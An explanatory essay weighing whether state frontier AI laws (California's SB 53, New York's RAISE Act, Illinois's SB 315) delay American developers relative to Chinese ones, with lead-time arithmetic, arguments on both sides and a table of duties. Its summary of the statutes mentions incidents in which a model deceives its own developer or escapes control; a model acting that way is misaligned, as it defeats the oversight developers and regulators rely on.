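# Whether state frontier AI laws slow American developers relative to Chinese ones

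## The question and the background it needs

State frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that all three require developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, describe new models when they release them, and report serious incidents to the state.

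Some critics of state frontier AI laws argue that if American developers have to obey them, Chinese developers will catch up or pull ahead. This is the race objection. The American lead is the time between an American model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model reaching the same level, and the objection predicts that state laws shorten it.

The main American developers, with their models in parentheses, are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. The most important Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model that anyone could download, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a public American model had reached 93 days earlier.

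### The four measures

The first attempt, California's SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). A working group Newsom then convened published its report in June 2025, and an analysis for the California Assembly describes SB 53 as a much narrower, "very light-touch" bill that seeks to carry out the group's recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act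 for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP's *The New Frontier*, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is the first of these laws to require independent audits, which begin a year later.

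In early December 2026, only SB 53 is in force, and it has been for eleven months. Any claim about how the New York and Illinois laws affect the American lead is still a forecast. SB 1047 never took effect, but it shows what a heavier law would look like. Objections to it do not necessarily apply to its successors.

The enacted laws define their main terms in nearly the same words. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The same definitions appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*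 and in the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The statutes require three kinds of document. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must include more information in theirs. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents are deaths or injuries caused by stolen or tampered-with models or by loss of control of a model, any harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes, and cases where a model deceives its own developer, outside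 a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

### Compute, weights and two kinds of rule

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single multiplication or addition. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, while 100,000 such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days. The statutory count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer adds afterwards. Legislators use compute as a stand-in for capability, but the two are loosely related because better methods can produce a more capable model with fewer operations, as Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025).

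Training produces a set of weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their best models, or publish them for anyone to download and run, which makes the model "open-weight". Several leading Chinese models are open-weight. Nobody can recall published weights, so a rule that applies after release can do little to control them. Comparisons of how far China is behind the frontier also often date a model from the day its weights were released, because that date is public.

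The most important distinction in this dispute is between regulating how a company develops a model and regulating the act of offering it to users. SB 1047 would have placed substantial requirements on development. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, before initial training began, developers would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely. SB 53 dropped those requirements and focused on deployment. A deployment rule applies when a company offers a model to users in a market, wherever it trained the model. The clearest example is the transparency report, which the developer must publish before or when it releases the model. The statutes define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the weights but not giving the model to outside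 testers for evaluation.

A rule on development can delay training and everything that builds on it. In practice it reaches only companies the state can enforce it against, which probably means American ones. A rule on deployment can delay a release without affecting the research, and as written it applies equally to Chinese and Californian companies that offer a model in California.

The enacted laws only partly fit the second type. The safety framework must cover models that only the developer's own staff use, and large frontier developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of that internal use. New York's Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The distinction also matters for federal legislation. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years restrict state laws that specifically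 regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Displacing state law with federal law is called preemption. How much of SB 53 such a clause would preempt depends on which of its duties a court would class as regulating development.

### The question in days

Take some fixed level of capability. Call the date on which the first American model reaches it T_US, and the date on which the first Chinese model reaches it T_CN. The lead at that level is T_CN − T_US. Now suppose a law delays the American model by d_US days and the Chinese model by d_CN days. The new lead is

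(T_CN + d_CN) − (T_US + d_US) = (T_CN − T_US) − (d_US − d_CN).

The lead therefore shrinks by d_US − d_CN, the relative delay. The race objection is about this difference, so the American delay alone is not enough to evaluate it.

The starting point is a lead of 64 days. By Raschka's figures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the level in question that long before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The figure of 93 days given earlier counts from the same day to 3 December, so it measures how old China's best published level had become by then, not how long China took to reach it. The delays below are invented to show how the calculation works.

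| American delay (d_US) | Chinese delay (d_CN) | Relative delay | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0 days | 0 days | 64 days |
| 10 days | 0 days | 10 days | 54 days |
| 10 days | 4 days | 6 days | 58 days |
| 10 days | 10 days | 0 days | 64 days |
| 5 days | 15 days | −10 days | 74 days |

A law that delays American and Chinese developers equally, whether by ten days or a hundred, leaves the American lead unchanged. Users would wait longer for better models, which may be a good reason to dislike the law, but that is separate from the race objection. To erase the lead, a law would have to delay American developers by 64 days more than Chinese ones.

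It is easy to miscalculate a law's effect on the American lead by confusing a delay that happens once with one that accumulates. If a company finishes a model on schedule and then spends ten days on paperwork while its researchers start the next one, every release comes ten days late and the lead stays ten days shorter. If the next project can't start until the paperwork is done, the company is fifty days behind after five models. A law that slowed research by 1 percent would set a company back between three and four days in the first year, and as much again in each year after. People who think the laws are harmless tend to assume a one-off delay, while people who think they are dangerous tend to assume an accumulating one, often without either side saying so.

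A law that leaves Chinese companies alone can still make d_CN greater than zero. To the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models after release, a late American release delays them too, so part of d_US passes into d_CN. China's own rules also take time. A public generative AI service there must go through filing, in which the internet regulator assesses and registers it before launch. T_CN already includes that time, which helps explain the size of the lead but is not changed by an American state law.

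The comparison also depends on which date is used. Public comparisons use release dates, but Raschka cautions that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A deployment rule could delay a model's release to customers without delaying when the developer has it. The release date matters for market share, while the date the developer has the model matters more for which country's laboratories or armed forces hold the stronger system. Likewise, a law that kept a Chinese model out of California for a month would cost its maker some sales, but it would not change the lead in capability if the model launched in China on time.

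### What has to hold for the objection to succeed

A state law shortens the lead in the way the race objection describes only if it meets four conditions. A fifth condition must hold for the effect to be observable.

1. **The law covers the leading American firms.** A rule that misses the companies at the front cannot slow the front. Whether a firm falls inside depends on its training compute and, for the heavier duties, on its revenue.

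2. **It demands more than those firms already do.** If a company would have published the same framework anyway, the law adds no delay. California's legislature itself found that the major developers had already taken up such frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them consistently or in enough detail. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank of state bills with international and industry frameworks, concluded that the bills which became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice. This condition can change over time, however. A duty that costs nothing today begins to bind on the day a company would like to drop the practice.

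3. **The extra work delays capability.** Lawyers and policy staff can write a report while engineers finish the model, and then the law costs money but no days. It costs days only if something has to wait: a training run, a release, or the researchers themselves.

4. **It spares Chinese rivals, or at least burdens them less.** The wording of the laws does not exempt foreign companies. The thresholds may do so in practice: in October 2025 Singer and Phillips-Robins judged that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the compute line. A law that binds a company on paper may also be hard to enforce against one with no staff or assets in the United States.

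5. **The effect stands out from ordinary variation.** Failing this test would not show the objection to be false. A relative delay of three days could be real and still invisible, because the lead moves about a great deal for other reasons. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 trailed the American frontier by 130 days when its weights came out, Kimi K3 by 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 64. The choice of yardstick moves the figure too: Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate from Mozilla that is about a month longer than the 93 days given above.

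## The case that state laws help China catch up

People who make the race objection start from the short American lead, which the figures above support. They also argue that a demanding law in one large state affects the model everyone gets, because a developer trains a frontier model once and offers it across the country. Complying requires legal caution, as well as staff and money that could have gone into the next model, and every additional state can ask for something different. Chinese developers, meanwhile, answer to one national government. An advocate of this view needs to show only that state laws cause some relative delay, even if no single law is crushing.

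The advocates also think the benefits of winning the AI race are large enough to make small losses matter. In the introduction to its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economically and militarily (quoted in Time, 2025). Senator Ted Cruz told reporters that the winner's values "will affect all of AI" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

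### The argument against SB 1047

Fortune (2024) reported that by July 2024 opponents of SB 1047 were warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made the fullest version of this argument in a letter of 2 August to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. It argued that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models, which made this "the worst time" to add unproven burdens. As the firm read the bill, developers would have had to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, hire outside auditors and build in a way to shut a model down. Fines would have started at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power and risen to 30 percent for later violations.

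Nineteen days later, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in a letter to Wiener that a federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China, while SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California (OpenAI, 2024). His main objection was to states regulating frontier models, which he wanted left to the federal government. He was content for states to legislate on deepfakes and biased hiring.

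Some of the opposition to these laws only partly fits the argument that they help China. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, feared for American competitiveness but did not mention China. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The California Approach* called rules like SB 1047 a threat to American "hegemony in the AI race", citing vague definitions and what it considered impossibly high standards for models before release. It also welcomed the prospect of companies moving from California to Texas, which would not help China.

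### The argument in Washington

Advocates often quote Vice President J. D. Vance, but his remarks are weak support for a claim about frontier laws and China. In February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry, but he was criticising European rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) shows. That June a podcast host asked him about a proposed federal ban on state AI regulation, and he replied that he could "kind of go both ways". He didn't want California's "progressive regulations" to control AI, but he wanted to protect country musicians from having their work copied. China does not come up in Media Matters' transcript of the exchange, *Theo Von calls AI provision in GOP's One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025).

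In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), the White House called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether that bureaucracy was state or federal. It proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, but promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It did not say whether a frontier AI law would count as burdensome or prudent.

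On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the most official statement of the race objection so far. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), starts from the premise that the United States is in a race with "adversaries" and that its companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. Trump then gave three reasons why state laws get in the way:

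- Fifty different regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.
- Some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models.
- Some states regulate conduct beyond their own borders.

The only state law Trump named was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. He used it to illustrate his complaint about bias, which has little to do with speed. He did not name China or estimate how long any state law had delayed a model.

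An earlier draft of the order criticized SB 53 directly. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, by Hendrix (2025), describes the draft's complaint that the most restrictive states would dictate national policy at the expense of American "domination". The draft also called SB 53 a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on speculation, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. Trump signed a version without that passage, but the order could still be used against laws like SB 53. He told the Commerce Secretary to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones. His list of subjects on which his advisers must not propose overriding the states includes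 child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI, but not frontier safety.

At the signing, Trump argued that China's Xi Jinping had no comparable restraints, whereas American companies faced fifty states and needed "one source of approval or disapproval", according to States Newsroom's *Trump signs order intended to block states from regulating AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, so his remark applies to a stricter kind of law than those states have enacted.

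### A thousand bills and three laws

Many advocates who make this objection cite the number of state bills. In September 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He argued in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (Thierer, 2025) that letting a patchwork of state laws develop would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" as the race with China got under way. The R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*, an article from that July, attributed more than 240 of the bills to California, New York, Colorado and Illinois, and cited a survey that found 57 definitions of AI or automated decision systems in state proposals.

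James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt, two advisers at the law firm Dentons, argued in Fortune in January 2026 that the state patchwork was "helping China". They counted more than 1,200 bills introduced in 2025 and at least 145 enacted. Their main example was a self-driving start-up that had gone out of business, and their other examples concerned hiring tools and privacy. These counts are very little evidence about frontier laws, because most of the bills concern other things, such as hiring software, chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, or the privacy of personal data. The three frontier laws also avoid the problem of 57 definitions, because their main definitions nearly match.

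Thierer's proposals deal with state rules on frontier models separately from rules on bias. He asked Congress to override the frontier model rules, arguing that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to write them well. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas who testified at the same hearing, was talking specifically about frontier models.

David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, did not think SB 53 was bad by itself, MeriTalk reported in the autumn of 2025. He worried about every state having its own reports and deadlines, which he thought might be worse than the European Union's arrangement, since the EU at least tried to harmonize its rules. He criticized Colorado's law most harshly. His objection to SB 53 is therefore an objection to every state passing its own version. As of December 2026, three states have such laws.

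### How a law would shorten the lead

The advocates propose several routes from a state law to a shorter lead. They are worth separating because they would leave different evidence.

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz argued that laws like New York's RAISE Act would make small companies move money and people from building products to compliance. They were writing about the version the state legislature had passed, not the amended law. This diversion would affect the American lead over China only if it took researchers' time as well as lawyers'. If it does, the companies the law covers should have engineers assigned to state compliance, and the time between their model releases should grow relative to that of Chinese developers.

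**Conflicting duties.** Frazier (2025), in *Kevin Frazier Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, gave the most specific account of how a law could delay capability itself. He compared AI with pork, because the Supreme Court had upheld a California law on how farmers raise the pigs whose meat is sold there. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the others elsewhere. Frazier argued that a developer can't do the same with a frontier model, because no laboratory can afford 50 training runs that each last for months. He said contradictory state laws would force the laboratory to change its training schedule, which would delay the model for everyone. The podcast page for *Who Regulates AI*, Andreessen Horowitz's interview with Frazier, applies the argument to international competition: "Fragmentation at home means losing ground abroad."

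Frazier testified eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53. If he is right, a developer should be able to name two duties it cannot meet with the same model, or a training run it rescheduled because of such duties. These problems should also increase once the New York and Illinois laws take effect. His argument is a good one against laws that prescribe how to train a model, but much weaker against laws that mostly require documents about a model, since a company can write three reports on one training run.

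**Exposed secrets.** In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz warned that the reports SB 1047 required would contain highly confidential information, which a competitor could obtain with a simple public records request. If a Chinese developer used that information to release models sooner, the American lead would shrink even if no American model were delayed. In the previous section's arithmetic, d_CN would be negative. Evidence for this would be a training method or design detail that became public only through a state filing and that a Chinese developer then used. A safety framework that describes how a company tests for dangerous capabilities would help a rival much less than instructions for training a model.

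**Legal risk.** A company that fears liability may hold a model back or keep its weights private. Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them responsible for what other people did with those models, and that few entrepreneurs would build on a model its developer could switch off. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that Wiener had tried to address this concern with amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". Perault and Ramaswamy raised the concern again about New York, arguing that a developer could face liability there because someone else had deployed its open model in the state, even if the developer had prohibited it. They also objected that a company required to assess a model's risks but not its benefits may shelve a useful model.

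If this argument is right, American developers should have published weights less often, or later, since January 2026, and should be taking longer to release finished models. Some might skip California altogether. As a precedent, Lofgren cited Meta, which had recently decided not to release an advanced model in Europe. China would benefit mainly by gaining influence. The White House wrote in the Action Plan that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value", and if American companies stop publishing them, users abroad will build on Chinese ones. The effect on the American lead in capability is less clear, because Chinese developers can download American weights too and would also lose out if fewer were published.

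Andreessen Horowitz added that developers might leave for other states or countries, including China. A move from San Francisco to Austin would not change the American lead, so the relevant prediction is that researchers or companies would move abroad and cite the laws as their reason.

**Burdens on start-ups.** The most common complaint is that state laws burden start-ups. It appears in the executive order and in remarks by Sacks, who in October 2025 accused Anthropic of driving a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) argues that established companies with large legal departments can cope with many differing state laws, while start-ups with little capital cannot. If so, one would expect fewer new companies to train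 frontier models, and some to stop just short of a threshold.

This argument fits the race objection poorly, though, because the companies that set the American lead today mostly have large legal departments, and the heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues. The best reply is that today's start-up may be the leading laboratory in a few years. Andreessen Horowitz also pointed out in 2024 that fixed compute thresholds cover more companies every year. It cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, a developer now training with 10^25 operations would reach 10^26 in about twenty months. But a small company that crossed the compute threshold would still avoid the heaviest duties until its revenue grew large enough.

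A short American lead makes every source of delay matter more. By Raschka's measure, a relative delay of ten days would have used up 8 percent of the lead when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and 16 percent when Kimi K3.1 Pro did. If the lead keeps shrinking, a law that was tolerable when it passed could later do serious harm, even if its text stays the same. This is probably the most persuasive part of the case, but it is hard to prove. Andreessen Horowitz described Chinese companies as rapidly catching up in August 2024, when no state frontier law was in force anywhere, so something else was already closing the gap. To show that the laws are to blame, advocates need evidence that the lead has shrunk faster than it would have without them.

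## The case that the laws make no measurable difference, or help

People who reject the race objection do so for different reasons, some of which conflict. The sponsors of SB 53 say it mostly requires companies to do what they had already promised. Researchers who helped shape its approach want the information it produces and accept that gathering it may burden developers. Some advocates of tougher rules consider it too weak to change what companies do, while other defenders think such laws strengthen the American position by protecting models from theft and increasing trust in them. These last two views are hard to reconcile, because a law that doesn't change what companies do can't improve their security.

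### The sponsors

Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and he defended SB 53 largely on the grounds that it would add little. His July 2025 announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described the new duties as codifying voluntary commitments that companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. The duties would apply only to "a small number of well-resourced companies". Wiener said the bill "strikes the right balance" between innovation and guardrails.

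He also promised a level playing field. If safety testing is voluntary, a company that spends two weeks on it before a release falls two weeks behind a competitor that skips it, so each has a reason to skip it. A testing rule that applied to every company could remove that reason. But SB 53 sets no minimum amount of testing, so it mainly evens out what companies disclose.

Wiener intended one part of SB 53 to speed up AI development. CalCompute, a public computing cluster at the University of California, would give start-ups and academic researchers free or cheap computing power. That could help new companies, but the companies responsible for the American lead have far more computing power than a university cluster is likely to offer.

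Governor Newsom's position is less consistent. In his SB 1047 veto message, quoted by CSIS, he objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only above a high compute threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, his signing statement presented it as a blueprint for other states and an example of "well-balanced AI policies", but he has also said that it "does a little, not enough". Newsom and Wiener both spoke before the law took effect, so their claims are predictions, and they had more reason than any other politicians to make them.

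### Disclosure as a way to gather evidence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by the working group that Newsom convened after the veto, took no position on any bill. It found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry and recommended that the state "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their models and safety practices, and whistleblowers, outside evaluators and incident reports would help others to check it. The group wanted "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce the information needed to write better rules later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly describes the purpose of SB 53 as building the "information infrastructure" for future policy.

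*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that legislators face a dilemma, because acting early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by letting companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices as long as they disclose the evidence behind them. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

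This argument holds even if the laws delay American models somewhat, as long as they slow developers less than a badly designed law passed in a hurry after an accident would. Disclosure rules that delayed a model by ten days would be worthwhile if they prevented a licensing scheme that would have delayed it by months.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in June 2026 the federal government effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. It calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". According to CSIS, an export control directive of 12 June also barred people who were not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. These measures restricted American releases far more directly than a duty to publish documents does. But they also count against the evidence argument,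 because SB 53 had been in force for more than five months and its disclosures did not prevent federal intervention.

Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "should not" be the last step, and that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. This may also worry people who fear heavier laws, because if evidence from today's light law leads to a stricter one, the eventual effect on the American lead could be larger than any effect visible now.

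### Which bills passed

Legislators dropped most of the provisions that could have caused long delays. The Carnegie Endowment observed in July 2025 that the controversy over SB 1047 had helped shift state bills from liability towards transparency. CSIS later compared six state bills, and none of the newer ones included SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, and California legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, but neither final text includes it.

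CSIS also found that European Union law covers more models and more kinds of risk than any current American state law. Its heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have considered SB 1047 too burdensome. American developers also sell in Europe, and if a company has already assessed a model's risks and written a safety framework for European regulators, the state laws can delay it only through their additional requirements.

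That is a good reason to expect small effects, but it is weaker evidence than it first looks, because Anthropic wrote the industry proposal in the comparison to influence legislators. A law's resemblance to that proposal shows that one company found such a law acceptable, but not that every company was already doing what it requires. However, CSIS cites a University of Oxford study that found extensive overlap between several companies' published frameworks and the European code.

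Companies may also publish a framework without following it. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A law that enforced what the industry says it does would mean new work for the other four. The claim that the law mirrors industry practice may therefore be true only of the leading companies, though these matter most to the objection that state laws slow American developers relative to Chinese ones.

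### Too weak to slow anyone

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argued in November 2025 that SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. It had several complaints:

- The state has no systematic way to check whether a company keeps its commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.
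- The commitments don't have to be any good. A company could publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant.
- A company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.
- A company that regrets a commitment can drop it by publishing a new policy.

ARI was not writing about China, but if it is right, the race objection has very little support. A developer can always choose a framework that does not delay it, so the direct burden is writing documents, and d_US, the American delay, is close to zero.

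SB 53 could still delay some releases because, as ARI notes, it makes developers legally accountable for the commitments they publish. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until certain tests are finished, and the tests run late. Without the law, it could release the model anyway and accept some embarrassment, but under SB 53 it must wait, revise the promise publicly or risk a penalty. Any delay would probably be short, since the company can revise the promise quickly, but it would come when the company was in a hurry. A company that expects this may promise less to begin with, which would protect its schedule but defeat much of the law's purpose.

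The other reason is that ARI was judging California's law alone. It preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed, which required developers to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. That duty could delay a release. New York has since amended the Act, and ARI wrote later in 2026 that "no law on the books" required a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. It also reported that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years, which suggests that published commitments don't hold companies back much.

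### Security and trust

The most ambitious defence is that frontier laws help the United States stay ahead, for instance by making models harder to steal. If a Chinese developer stole the weights of an American model, it would have the model without training it, and the American lead at that level of capability would shrink to the time between the end of training and the theft. CSIS found that nearly all the frameworks it compared, including the state laws, require security measures such as protecting weights from unauthorized access. It also noted that the White House's AI Action Plan warned against American technology being "misused or stolen by malicious actors".

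The arithmetic supports this argument if the laws do improve security. With a lead of 64 days, a theft on the day training ended would eliminate the whole lead. A law that caused a relative delay of two days would offset that delay if it reduced the probability of such a theft by about 3 percentage points (2/64 ≈ 0.03). This somewhat overstates the loss from theft, because stolen weights don't include the chips to run a model at scale or the researchers to build the next one.

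The argument's doubtful step is the claim that the law improves security. SB 53 makes a large frontier developer describe how it protects its weights, but as ARI's criticism implies, a developer can comply by describing weak protection. The law might still help, because executives may not want to publish an embarrassing description or be held responsible for a false one. A developer that tightened its security because it had to publish a framework would be good evidence of this.

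Disclosure could also make security worse. R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* applies Andreessen Horowitz's worry about exposed secrets to SB 53, and adds that transparency reports could reveal vulnerabilities. Wiener responded by letting companies publish in redacted form. That should work for obvious secrets, but a company can only remove details it recognises as sensitive.

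The argument about trust is that people and governments will adopt American AI more readily if they believe somebody oversees it. CSIS thinks a federal framework that builds on the state ones could, in theory, increase trust in American technology abroad. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. They thought careful policy could ease those worries, but the survey didn't test whether a disclosure law would do so.

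Even if trust does rise, it would affect the lead slowly and indirectly, because customers would have to buy more American AI and developers would have to spend the extra revenue on research and computing power. The argument is mainly about market share, and it doesn't clearly favour state laws. In *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*, John Dearie of the Center for American Entrepreneurship makes the same case for public confidence, but he uses it to argue for one national framework and against state-by-state rules.

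### Support for disclosure, with doubts about the states

Many people who dislike state regulation of AI don't object to making frontier developers disclose their safety practices. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's report of October 2026, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. He accepts the basic method of the three state laws, but his reasoning is also grounds to distrust laws that tell developers how to build a model.

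Some free-market sources take similar positions. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limited scope but warns that compliance will get harder if five or ten more states adopt their own definitions. It cites the RAISE Act's separate thresholds, which New York has since dropped, as one example. Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* compares state rules to Europe's and calls on Congress to override the state rules, but would still require frontier developers to publish safety and security protocols. Townhall's conservative column *The Real AI Risk Isn't Regulation. It's Strategic Blindness* (2026) supports President Trump's concern about rules that weaken America's competitive edge, but sees "a vast difference" between regulating AI into paralysis and scrutinizing a few frontier systems.

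For these writers, much of the dispute is about who should regulate. Federal rules would end the problem of differing state versions, but they would not necessarily be lighter. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes a federal bill that would require reports on new models and critical incidents, much as the states do. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Suspending development could delay a developer far longer than preparing a transparency report.

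### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree on five points that bear on the lead.

| Point in dispute | The race objection | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The laws burden start-ups, and a fixed compute threshold covers more companies every year | The heaviest duties apply only to a few rich companies |
| Added burden | Compliance takes staff and time, and makes companies cautious | Companies had already promised most of it, and can revise their promises |
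| Reach over Chinese firms | Chinese developers fall below the thresholds or can ignore the laws | The laws apply to any covered company that offers a model in the state |
| Chinese rules at home | Chinese developers face no comparable restraints | They must complete filing before launching a public service |
| Where state law is heading | More states will pass different and stricter laws | States are copying one another, and a federal standard could take over |

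The first question is whether the laws add to American developers' burden, because the two points about Chinese companies matter only if there is an American delay to compare with theirs.

The direction of state law is hardest to judge because both sides can cite Illinois. OpenAI has endorsed the three similar laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. All three laws let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. That should limit duplication if Congress acts.

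But Illinois also requires outside audits, and a pending Michigan bill would too, while a Massachusetts bill leaves them optional. It is unclear how much work an audit adds. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls in September 2026. If they carry it out, much of the work Illinois requires will be under way before its audit duty begins in 2028. If they back away from it, Illinois will be requiring work they would rather not do, and the audit could start to slow them down.

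## What each law requires and which duties could delay a model

A duty can delay a model only if the company must complete it before training or releasing the model. A report due after release takes staff time but doesn't delay that release. The table sorts the duties in the four official texts by when they apply. In the enacted laws, most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

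| When | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Cybersecurity, shutdown capability, written safety protocol | Nothing | Disclosure statement on file, if the company develops in New York | Disclosure statement on file, if the company develops in Illinois |
| Before release | Risk assessment, safeguards, no release at unreasonable risk | Whatever the company's own framework promises | As in SB 53, plus the disclosure statement | As in SB 53 from 2028, plus the disclosure statement |
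| At release | Signed compliance statement within 30 days | Transparency report, no later than release | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, with machine-readable summaries |
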